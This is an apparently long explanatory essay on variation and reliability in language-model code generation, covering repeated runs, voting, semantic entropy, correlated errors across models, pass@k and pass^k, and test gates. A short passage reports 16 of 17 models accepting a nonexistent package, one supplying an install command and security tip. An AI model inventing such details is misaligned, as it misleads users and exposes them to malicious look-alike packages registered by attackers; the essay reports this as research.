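A newer model gave varied but correct answers. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked 12 models to write a d-ary heap, a data structure that keeps the smallest item quick to reach. At temperature zero, Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 different versions per experiment, and Jacopin reports that every version was correct. In one experiment, ten runs in the language Rust produced six versions, all of which compiled and passed the tests. The versions differed in variable names, comments and code arrangement.

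The amount of variation in a model's output doesn't show whether the output is correct. Mistral Medium produced 50 different files in 50 Python runs, and all of them passed. It also produced 50 different files in 50 Rust runs, but only 31 compiled. Checking for exact matches gives the same result for both languages, complete variation, so it doesn't detect the Rust failures.

Jacopin used a single task, a heap, which is a textbook exercise that presumably appears many times in models' training data. The result shows that varying code can be consistently correct, but not how often this happens. Ten passes in a row are also weak evidence of a low error rate, since a model that is wrong one time in ten would pass ten independent runs about 35% of the time.

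Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, covered more tasks with fewer runs. They gave 43 requirements, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", to GPT-5 and asked for three situations that satisfy each requirement and three that violate it, all written in Alloy, a language for precisely describing a system's structure. They checked each of the 258 test cases against a reference version of the requirement. They ran the exercise three times and got 247, 251 and 246 valid test cases, or about 96% each time.

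For 33 of the 43 requirements, the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs, although the test cases themselves may have differed. A total can stay the same even when many individual results change, because gains can offset losses. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) makes this point about diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel instead of one at a time.

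Three runs also give only a rough idea of how much a score varies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises against ever reporting a single run, and cites work by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus on 60,000 agent runs, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. The GPT-5 runs were about 2 points apart, but another three could easily have been further apart under the same conditions.

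The GPT-5 study is more informative about errors that repeat. One requirement is that a professor cannot teach colleagues. In the reference, colleagues are professors who teach a course together, but GPT-5 treated any other professor as a colleague. It did so in every run, and all nine of its test cases meant to violate the rule were invalid. In every run it also treated "can see ads" as "must see ads" in at least one test case. Cunha and Macedo had seen their own students misread "colleagues" in the same way, so the wording is partly responsible. A user would not have caught the misreading by running the prompt again, because it recurred even when the text of the test cases changed.

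### Why programmers don't read compiler output

Programmers rarely read the machine code a compiler produces, and some expect to stop reading the code models produce too. Whether the comparison holds depends on why it is safe to ignore the compiler's output.

Fowler emphasizes determinism in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*. He accepts that prompts are a step up in abstraction from programming languages, as those were from machine code, but adds, quoting a colleague, that programmers are also "moving sideways into non-determinism". O'Reilly goes further and requires any such layer of abstraction to be deterministic.

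Van Doren disputes this premise in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* with a thought experiment. A compiler that randomly chose which of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots) would hold each value would produce a different file almost every time. The program would still do what its source code specifies, and nobody would need to read the output. But programmers would still have to review code from a model that always returned the same answer to the same prompt. If so, determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for ignoring the output.

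Another answer is that compilers preserve meaning. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, calls determinism the fundamental distinction, but most of its argument is about preserving meaning. A compiler may reorganise a program, but if it changes what the program does, the compiler has a bug. Van Doren agrees on this point. Java has an 892-page specification that defines what code will do, and prompts have nothing like it. When a model sorts alphabetically but the programmer wanted sign-up order, no rule settles what the prompt meant, and there is no fault in the tool to fix.

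The main code example from Trail of Bits fits this second answer better than the first. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 were each asked to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to an integer. All three returned the same code, but the article argues that the meaning had changed. In C, adding 1 to the largest possible integer has no defined result, while Python returns a larger number.

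It is debatable whether that makes the translation wrong. The two functions agree on every input for which C defines a result, and for the other inputs C allows any result, including a larger number. The translation does harm only if other code relied on how a particular compiler handled the overflow, and neither the prompt nor the C function contained that information.

Haldar accepts that models are non-deterministic but denies that this matters much. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!* he argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, programmers can't predict when memory clean-up will happen or in what order parallel threads will run, yet they still write dependable programs. He recommends handling models the same way, with clear specifications, tests and feedback loops.

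The comparison is weaker than it looks. Memory clean-up can happen at any moment, but the language limits its effects by guaranteeing that it won't remove data the program can still use. A model's variation has no such limits unless the programmer supplies them, which is the purpose of Haldar's specifications and tests. His reply is therefore only as good as those specifications and tests, and in making it he concedes most of what Van Doren says about prompts.

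### A deterministic model and one changed word

Even a deterministic server guarantees the same answer only for exactly the same prompt. If a colleague changed "list" to "directory" in the shop's prompt, the function could switch from sign-up order to alphabetical order in every later run because of the new wording, not chance.

Such changes occur in practice. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) gave ten models programming problems in their original wording and then in vaguer wording, for instance replacing "sort" with "arrange". They used greedy decoding and state that repeating the experiment gives identical results. On 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, the vaguer wording turned an average of 41 failures per model into passes and 43 passes into failures. Two of the models were commercial, and their answers may vary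 even at temperature zero. For the other eight, which the team ran on its own machines, the averages were 37 and 38.

The average score on these problems fell by only 0.2 percentage points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) reports that rewording a prompt template at temperature zero barely changed how well models generated test cases. GPT-4.1 scored 46.3% on one measure, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. This is good evidence that the wording didn't make the models better or worse overall, but individual answers may still have changed in both directions, as they did in the first case.

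Akli and colleagues also read 52 problems that one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved only after the rewording. In about a quarter of them, they attributed the success to a more general term, such as "network" in place of "graph". They suggest that the specific word had led the model to a memorised solution that didn't fit. This explanation is their interpretation of the measured changes from fail to pass.

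On average, longer prompts gave some protection against vague wording. On HumanEval, whose problems are little more than short descriptions, vaguer wording broke about 20 of the 164 solutions per model and repaired about 8. The LiveCodeBench problems also state constraints and give sample inputs and outputs, so a model can recover from one vague phrase. The shop's programmer could similarly add an example to the prompt, showing that Bob, Ann, Bob becomes Bob, Ann.

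The rewordings in that study usually changed several words at once, whereas Paul and colleagues look for the smallest change that makes the generated Java program behave differently. They replace words in a task description with related words, sort the results by closeness to the original, and work outwards until the program's behaviour changes. Harder tasks and advanced topics such as multi-threading tolerated less rewording. However, their related words include "protagonist" for "character" in a task about replacing a character in a piece of text, and a model might reasonably respond to that with a different program. The models were also old, such as Codex and Llama 2.

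Other studies find that models are sensitive to different kinds of change. In *Code Roulette* (2025), typing errors quickly altered the structure of generated code, while synonyms and paraphrases altered it less. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) finds that coding agents are sensitive to how the surrounding code is structured, even when its meaning stays the same. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2, a newer model, was substantially worse at predicting what programs would output after changes to the inputs or meaning-preserving changes to the programs.

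This favours Van Doren on the main point. The Java specification guarantees that renaming a variable consistently won't change what a program does. Programmers have no comparable rule for predicting what will happen when "list" becomes "directory" in a prompt, even with a deterministic server. Fowler's complaint still holds in a narrower form. A deterministic model would let a team rebuild a tested function from its stored prompt, but only until somebody edited the prompt.

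Haldar's remedy works equally well whether chance or the prompt's wording caused the problem. Either way, a test with Bob, Ann, Bob detects a function that returns names in alphabetical order. But somebody has to think of that test, and a programmer who forgot to mention the order in the prompt may also forget to test for it.

Programmers could also try to give the request a defined meaning. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) proposes using a model to help build a domain-specific language, a small formal language for one kind of task, and then using the model to translate ordinary requests into it. For the shop, the result might be a line such as `unique emails, order: signup`, which ordinary code would carry out the same way every time. The model could still write `order: alphabetical`, but the programmer would have only one short line to read, and it would state the order. In exchange,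 the programmer would give up some of the freedom of ordinary English. Van Doren warns that a prompt with a fixed meaning starts to look like a programming language, and *I still care about the code* (2025) similarly argues that making models fully predictable risks removing what makes them valuable.

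## What agreement between repeated answers shows

Sending the e-mail prompt again takes less foresight than writing a test for the order. If the second function returns the addresses in a different order, the programmer has to think about order, perhaps for the first time. Fowler advises people who use language models in general to ask the same question more than once, perhaps in different words, and compare the answers. He writes that "the difference in the answers can be as useful as the answers themselves." He would ask for a number at least three times, and would ask more than once even for code that calculates the number.

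A programmer who runs a prompt only a few times can easily miss a difference. Suppose one run in five returns the alphabetical function and the others keep sign-up order. If the runs are independent, so that one result doesn't make another more or less likely, the programmer will see a difference 32% of the time with two runs, 48% with three, 67% with five and 89% with ten. A difference gives the programmer something definite to investigate, but several matching answers are harder to interpret.

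### Votes, meanings and outputs

The simplest way to use repeated answers is to take the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in a 2023 paper. They had a model work through a problem several times and kept the final answer it reached most often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) points out that they meant it to raise accuracy, which it does. Other developers later began to treat the size of the majority as a measure of confidence, a different use that needs its own evidence.

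Voting works for short answers that match exactly. For sentences, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the answers by meaning. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and leave that judgement to a language model. They then measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form, the measure is

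$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where *p* is the share of answers in group *c*. Ten answers in one group give an entropy of 0. A split of eight to two gives 0.72, an even split gives 1, and ten different meanings give 3.32.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version based on exact wording scored 69%. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old. The method targets only what the team calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. The team states that the method does not help when a model's outputs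 are systematically bad.

Grouping by meaning works poorly for code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tested a language tool that judged whether programs meant the same thing. For over 80% of Python and SQL prompts, the tool put all the generated programs in one group, and the resulting scores were little better than chance at separating right programs from wrong ones. A tool like this might well group the shop's two functions together as "removes duplicates".

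Grouping programs by what they do works better. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes the usual procedure of running every program on the same test inputs and grouping those whose outputs all match. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) instead uses symbolic execution, which works out a program's behaviour for whole classes of inputs at once. Its system returns no answer when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

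Entropy ignores how much the groups differ in behaviour. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares two tasks, each with ten programs that split into groups of eight and two. The entropy was the same for both tasks, but the code was correct for only one of them. The paper proposes measuring how much the groups' behaviour differs as well as how many programs each contains.

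*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between programs to derive a lower bound on their error rate. If a task has one correct behaviour and two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one program is wrong. A single program must therefore be wrong at least half as often as two programs disagree. If two runs of the e-mail prompt produced different outputs 30% of the time, a single run would be wrong at least 15% of the time.

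The team tested 16 models on two collections of short Python problems, with ten programs per problem. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the problems with errors in one collection and 66% in the other, with no false alarms. Using 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by 8 percentage points. On most of the problems the method missed, all the programs were presumably wrong in the same way.

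The guarantee against false alarms holds only if there is one correct behaviour. The shop's original prompt allowed both functions, so the difference between them showed a gap in the prompt, not an error. Agreement does not guarantee that the programs are correct, because they could all make the same mistake. By the team's formula, a programmer needs 59 comparisons without a difference, each with new programs, to be 95% sure that two programs disagree at most 5% of the time. Even that would put no limit on how often the programs are wrong.

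### The arithmetic of five runs

Suppose a task has only two possible answers, such as sign-up order and alphabetical order, and a model is right on 70% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

The probability that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or 0.168, and the probability that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or 0.002. So when all five runs agree, they are right about 99% of the time.

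This calculation gives the model the same 70% chance of being right on every task. Suppose instead that the model misreads the same 20% of tasks on every run, always getting them wrong, and is right on 87.5% of runs for the others. A single run is still right 70% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. A programmer who knew only the error rate couldn't tell the two situations apart, but repeated runs would give very different results.

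| | Independent errors | 20% of tasks always misread |
|---|---|---|
| A single run is right | 70% | 70% |
| The majority of five is right | 84% | 79% |
| All five runs agree | 17% of tasks | 61% of tasks |
| A unanimous five is right | 99% | 67% |
| The majority is right when the vote is split | 81% | 97% |

When the misread tasks are included, a unanimous answer is less reliable than a single run. The misread tasks always produce five matching answers, while the others do so only about half the time, so the misread tasks make up a third of the unanimous results. A split vote is reassuring here because it shows that the task isn't one the model always misreads. Reliability falls further as the number of matching answers grows, with ten right only 51% of the time and twenty only 22%.

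The example leaves out tasks that a model gets right every time, which real models presumably also have. Suppose a model is always right on 60% of tasks, always wrong on 20% and right half the time on the rest. A single run is again right 70% of the time. A majority vote of five runs is also right 70% of the time, so voting gains nothing. When all five runs agree, the answer is right 75% of the time, so agreement is only slightly encouraging. Five matching answers look the same to the programmer in all of these situations, but their value depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes.

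### Mistakes that come back

Invented packages provide some of the clearest evidence of what agreement between repeated answers shows. A package is software that programmers install by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can then register such a name and put malicious code behind it. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and sent each one ten more times. They used four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama. The same invented name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases, in none of them in 39%, and in some of them in the other 18%.

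Some of these mistakes were close to random, while others recurred almost every time. A second run would give the programmer a reason to doubt a name in the 39%, but ten more runs would only appear to confirm a name in the 43%. Prompts with a recurring mistake were more likely to enter the sample, because they would have produced an invented name in the first round every time. The 43% therefore probably overstates the share of error-prone prompts whose mistakes recur. It is a better estimate of the share among invented names that programmers encounter, because recurring mistakes also appear more often in ordinary use.

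Multiple-choice questions show the same problem. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each question ten times and called a model consistent on it if at least nine answers matched. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions at low temperatures. The larger Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3. It answered 81% of those correctly, about the same as its average accuracy on all the questions, so consistency gave practically no extra assurance.

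A higher temperature can make agreement rarer but more informative. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B, a small model, was consistent on 53% of the questions and right on 81% of those. At 1, it was consistent on 11% and right on 94% of those, but its average accuracy fell from 59% to 43%. With greedy decoding on a deterministic server, agreement doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, because every answer repeats.

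Ding's audit is much larger, with 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three GPT-4.1 models. They ran each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The questions were either graduate-level science with four answer options or competition mathematics with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Ding measured how well agreement between runs predicted whether the majority answer was right, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The results ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 for science and from 0.31 to 0.59 for mathematics. The difference makes sense because random mistakes rarely coincide when there are a thousand possible answers.

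GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, was the most consistent, but its consistency was the least useful for judging whether its answers were right. At least 80% of the runs agreed on 77% of its science results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all its science results, so accepting only the answers with high agreement would barely have helped. On 28% of the questions, the model was consistently wrong for every student who tried it, even though the students had written their own prompts.

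These error rates are high partly because the GPT-4.1 prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. When the students asked the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason first, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Current models are also far more accurate, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of newer Claude models, with ten runs on each of 48 science questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's high-agreement answers. An agreement threshold that works for one model may therefore not work for another, even from the same company.

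### Asking a different model

A programmer who asks another company's model the same question may get the same mistake again. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

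Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the resulting risk. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two independent models would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.28, which is about what the team found in one set of tests, raises that to 2.3%. The most it could be is 5%, when the better model makes no mistake that the other doesn't share.

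Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. For some pairs, as many as 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. When the team read each model's verdict from its internal activity, using different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because, in the formula, the share depends on the models' error rates as well as their correlation. A programmer may gain more from a second model that is more accurate than from one that is from a different family, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the more accurate model's remaining mistakes are more likely to match the first model's.

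Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models and estimated that it was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

Newer models also share invented packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the prompts from the 2024 package study on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and all five models invented the same 104 names. These names made up under 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. The most frequent mistakes are therefore often shared between models. Churilov compared names across the whole set of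 prompts, so the overlap doesn't measure how likely a second model is to repeat a name in reply to the same prompt.

The prompt can also cause models to agree with each other. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user with a deadline asks for help with a package that doesn't exist. Of 17 models, 16 went along with the request. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example and even a security tip. Because the question assumed that the package existed, asking it again or asking another model mostly produced the same mistake.

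Sometimes the models agree because the reference answer is wrong. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models missed the same six of the 46 science questions they had in common. On one of them, all four chose option D where the official answer was B. Ding notes that a few of the questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, so some of these shared answers may not be mistakes.

### How people read several answers

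Voting and entropy follow fixed rules, but a programmer who asks the same question in three windows compares the answers by eye. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one, two or three AI-generated passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

Participants thought less of the AI's abilities when the passages disagreed. They also understood the passages better, although average scores differed little until the team adjusted for factors such as how many passages were correct and which one came first. This gain appeared with two passages but not with three, where some participants seem to have followed the majority.

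Nearly all participants followed the passages when they read only one or when the passages agreed. Of the 19 who started with the right answer and then read only wrong passages, 18 changed to the wrong answer. People were less likely to change when the passages disagreed, but most still did. Of the 16 who started with the right answer and then read two wrong passages and one right one, 11 changed. The questions tested what participants had read, and they weren't allowed to look anything up, so some may have been reporting the passages without believing them.

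A smaller study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), compared showing one GPT-4 answer with showing ten, all generated at a temperature of 1. The participants were 19 people at a university, nearly all graduate students, and each saw both displays for a single question. Their trust scores did not differ significantly between the displays, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

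In interviews, several participants described checking the answers against each other. One participant got ten conflicting answers and concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had received the same main answer each time, said they would not even have checked it on Google. A third took the variety as evidence that the model was knowledgeable, while accepting that some of the facts might be false.

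One of the questions shows why a majority can mislead. It asks which of three unrelated women has an elder brother. Keira has a brother but is the oldest child in her family. Clarissa and Olive are both youngest children, but Clarissa has a brother and Olive has a sister. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but in a set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, and some of those then contradict themselves. Someone who counted only the opening sentences would have chosen Keira, even though the two dissenting answers contained the correct reasoning.

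### Using a difference

The programmer with two different e-mail functions can find an input for which they return different outputs, such as Bob, Ann, Bob, and decide which output the shop needs. If the prompt already specified sign-up order, the alphabetical function is wrong and the programmer can discard it. If the prompt didn't specify an order, the programmer should add one and run the prompt again.

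Taking a vote would tend to settle that decision in favor of the model's most common answer, whether or not it is the one the programmer needs. For the programmer who needed an alphabetical directory, about 24% of runs return the right function, but a majority of five runs would be right only about 9% of the time.

When the answers agree, the programmer has some reason to stop running the prompt. In a simulation on his data, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed. This took about 20 runs per question on average instead of 50, and the final answers were wrong just as often.

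Rewording a question, as Fowler suggests, may reveal more than repeating it. It can expose mistakes that depend on one phrase, such as those that disappeared when Akli and colleagues made their prompts vaguer. If every version contains the same false assumption, such as naming a package that doesn't exist, rewording won't expose it.

Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims, of which exactly one must be true. A programmer could ask in one run whether a function always keeps sign-up order, and in another whether it can ever change the order. If the model answers yes both times, the programmer can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing which. But if the model wrongly answers yes to the first question and no to the second, its answers are consistent and don't reveal the mistake. To find it, the programmer needs evidence from outside the model, such as a test of the function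 or, for an invented package, a search of the registry.

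## Code checked once and models called every time

Testing the e-mail function once is worthwhile because the programmer then reuses the same code. If the shop instead sent its list to a model every night and asked for a copy without duplicates, checking last night's copy would be weak evidence that tonight's is correct. Programmers use models in both ways, sometimes for the same job.

Suppose a company needs the invoice number, date and total from every invoice its suppliers send. A programmer can have a model write a script that finds these fields, check the script on sample invoices and keep it. The script then handles later invoices without calling the model again. The programmer could instead build a product that sends each invoice to a model and asks for the three fields, so that every reply comes from a new run.

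### Keeping a script or calling a model

A saved script can still be wrong. If it reads dates as day first, it will misread 03/04 on an American supplier's invoice. It will make the same mistake every time, though, so the programmer can reproduce it, correct one line and add a test. For this reason, *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) recommends having models write data-analysis code instead of producing the results themselves, and describes the execution of validated code as "free of hallucinations". But if the model invented a tax rule while writing the script and nobody noticed, the script will apply that hallucinated rule to every invoice.

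Scripts also handle varied input badly. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of extracting data from 5,680 invoices, some poorly scanned, from hundreds of suppliers. One method used only regular expressions, which are fixed text patterns such as "two digits, a slash, two digits". Another sent each invoice to Claude Opus 4.5. A third used a fixed program that controlled the steps and called the same model only to extract fields in a preset format.

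| Method | Key fields right | Line items right | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| One model call per invoice | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |
| Fixed program with model calls inside it | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds (median) |

The text patterns found only about one in ten customer names and amounts of money. A script written for one supplier whose layout never changes would presumably do far better.

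A working script soon uses fewer tokens than calling the model every time. On 400 simpler tasks, which involved calling the right function with the right values, Trooskens and colleagues used 9,600 tokens to generate code once, compared with 552 for each direct request to the model. Reusing the code therefore took fewer tokens after about 17 requests. This comparison counts only tokens, not the time a person spends specifying the task and checking the code. Checking mattered because 16 of the 400 attempts produced valid code with wrong outputs, which the team caught by comparing them with known answers.

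### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two figures describe how a model does over several runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If each run has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is 43%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 100%.

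Pass@k suits a programmer who asks for eight scripts and needs one that works, provided a test can identify it. Pass^k is a better fit for the product that reads invoices, because the company uses every reply. The same calculation gives the chance that a batch of eight different invoices comes back without a mistake. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that have to behave consistently.

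Runs of the same invoice are often not independent. Suppose the model always misreads one supplier's layout, which accounts for 10% of invoices, and reads all the others correctly. If the company runs every invoice eight times, pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%, the same as the success rate for a single run, because each invoice gets the same result every time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that runs can also share a prompt template or cached data, and advises investigating when the measured figures are far from what independence would predict.

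Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each model as an agent 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding part of an order. A run succeeded only if it left the right records in the database and changed nothing else. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs, and on 47.5% of the tasks it succeeded all 20 times. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have done so on fewer than one task in a thousand. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, so a business could try to identify those and keep them away from the agent. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, but every time on only 10.9%.

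Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual way to estimate both figures for a task from *m* runs, of which *c* succeeded:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The formulas count the ways of choosing *k* runs from the *m*. With nine successes in ten runs, half of the possible sets of five runs exclude the failed one, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%.

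Each run has to be a separate answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows that if an evaluation counts one program's tests as the runs, a program that passes two of its five tests gets a pass@5 of 100%, even though the model wrote only one program and it failed.

### What thirty clean runs show

Suppose the programmer tries the invoice reader on 30 invoices and finds no mistakes. A model with a 9.5% error rate would produce this result about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 9.5% is the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a month therefore can't rule out about 950 mistakes a month. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

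This calculation assumes that the test invoices resemble the ones the product will receive, that the results are independent and that the checker notices every mistake. The assumption of independence can easily fail. If the 30 invoices come from three suppliers, and the model either can handle a supplier's layout or can't, the programmer has only three independent results. The upper limit is then 63% of suppliers. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* describes the same problem with test questions about a shared passage of text. Treating those questions as independent makes the margin of error too small.

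A September 2026 paper proposes a standard for reporting such results. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, asks researchers to report how well a model does on average, how much its results vary between runs, and how precisely they have estimated its performance. For pass-or-fail results, Ortin recommends a method called the Wilson interval. After 30 clean runs, the simplest textbook formula puts the error rate at zero with no margin at all, while the Wilson interval goes from 0 to 11.4%. (This is higher than 9.5% mainly because the interval allows for errors in both directions.)

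Ortin also recommends adding runs until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. To get a Wilson interval 10 percentage points wide, a programmer would need 35 runs if the model made no mistakes, but about 380 if it was right half the time.

To demonstrate the method, Ortin had two models attempt all 164 HumanEval problems repeatedly, at a temperature of 2 to exaggerate the variation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 93.4% on average and needed 30 passes through the problems to reach the target precision. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 82.4% and needed 67 passes because its score varied more. The resulting intervals are less than one percentage point wide, but they apply only to these 164 problems, and more runs would not show how well either model does other tasks, such as reading invoices.

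An estimate also applies only to one model, prompt and configuration. If the provider updates the model, the team needs new runs to estimate its error rate, because the earlier runs are direct evidence only about the old version. Because a service can change under the same model name, Ortin asks researchers to record the date and time of their runs. An update doesn't affect the kept script unless the team asks the new model to rewrite it.

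### Scoring tests by pass rate

A conventional test compares an output with one expected result. According to *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), such strict comparisons are nearly impossible for products built on language models. Even when an output has one right value, such as an invoice total, the model may return it on some runs and not others, so teams run each case several times and record the share of runs that pass. Wampler, in *How Can We Test Enterprise AI Applications?*, calls small, focused suites for such products "unit benchmarks", by analogy with the unit tests that programmers write for individual functions.

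Anthropic suggests starting an evaluation with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. It also recommends a regression suite of tasks the product already handles, where the product should score close to 100%. The right threshold depends on the product. One of Willison's examples, an evaluation of how well models write haikus, uses a pass threshold of 0.8, which would be far too low for invoice totals.

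A poor model can pass even a strict threshold by luck. Suppose the company releases a new version only if it reads at least 28 of 30 test invoices correctly. A version with an error rate of 10% would pass 41% of the time. Programmers often rerun a test that fails unexpectedly, and if the team reran the whole suite once after a failure, this version would pass 65% of the time.

A drop of three points after a change to the prompt may be due to chance rather than a change in quality, given the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between single runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce that spread, and with one model it lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

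A team that calls a model by its dated name has time to run its test suite on a new version before switching, but it should still rerun the suite occasionally.

### Gates, retries and fallbacks

A test suite estimates how often the product will be wrong, while a gate checks each reply as it arrives. A format gate might require an invoice number, a valid date and a numeric total. If the model returns a total of 1,240 when the invoice says 1,420, the reply still passes. A content gate could check that the line items add up to the total. In a medical example from Trooskens and colleagues, a program sends a case to a human reviewer if the model extracts a blood sugar measurement outside the plausible range, but a wrong value within the range would get through.

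When a reply fails, the product can call the model again. Retrying takes time and money, and a few users experience most of the delay. In the invoice study, the fixed program that called a model took a median of 2.7 seconds per invoice but a mean of 10.3 seconds. About 10% of invoices needed retries, and the slowest took 183 seconds.

Retries can also let more mistakes through. Suppose the model misreads 10% of invoices and the gate catches 80% of wrong replies. Without retries, 2% of invoices end up with a wrong total. With two retries, the share rises only to 2.2% if each run is independent. But suppose the model misreads the same 10% of invoices every time, with a different wrong total on each run. Each retry then gives another wrong total a 20% chance of passing the gate, and 4.9% of invoices end up wrong. It is therefore safer to limit retries and send the remaining invoices elsewhere.

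The company can fall back on ordinary code, such as a tested script for a supplier whose layout it knows. The poor results for text patterns suggest that a general script would be a bad substitute, so a person will probably have to read the rest. Ordinary code can also do part of the job from the start. Wampler describes a healthcare chatbot in which a model recognises the many ways patients ask for a repeat prescription, and the chatbot then gives a fixed response. The model can still misclassify a request, but it can't invent instructions for getting the prescription.

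### How student teams tested their products

In *Testing the Untestable?*, one of the few studies of how people test such products, Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 individual reports by students in a third-year software course. The students had worked in 21 teams, each building an application with a language model as a core feature, such as a meal planner or a digital wardrobe. The researchers used ChatGPT to extract and label passages about testing, and two of them checked every label.

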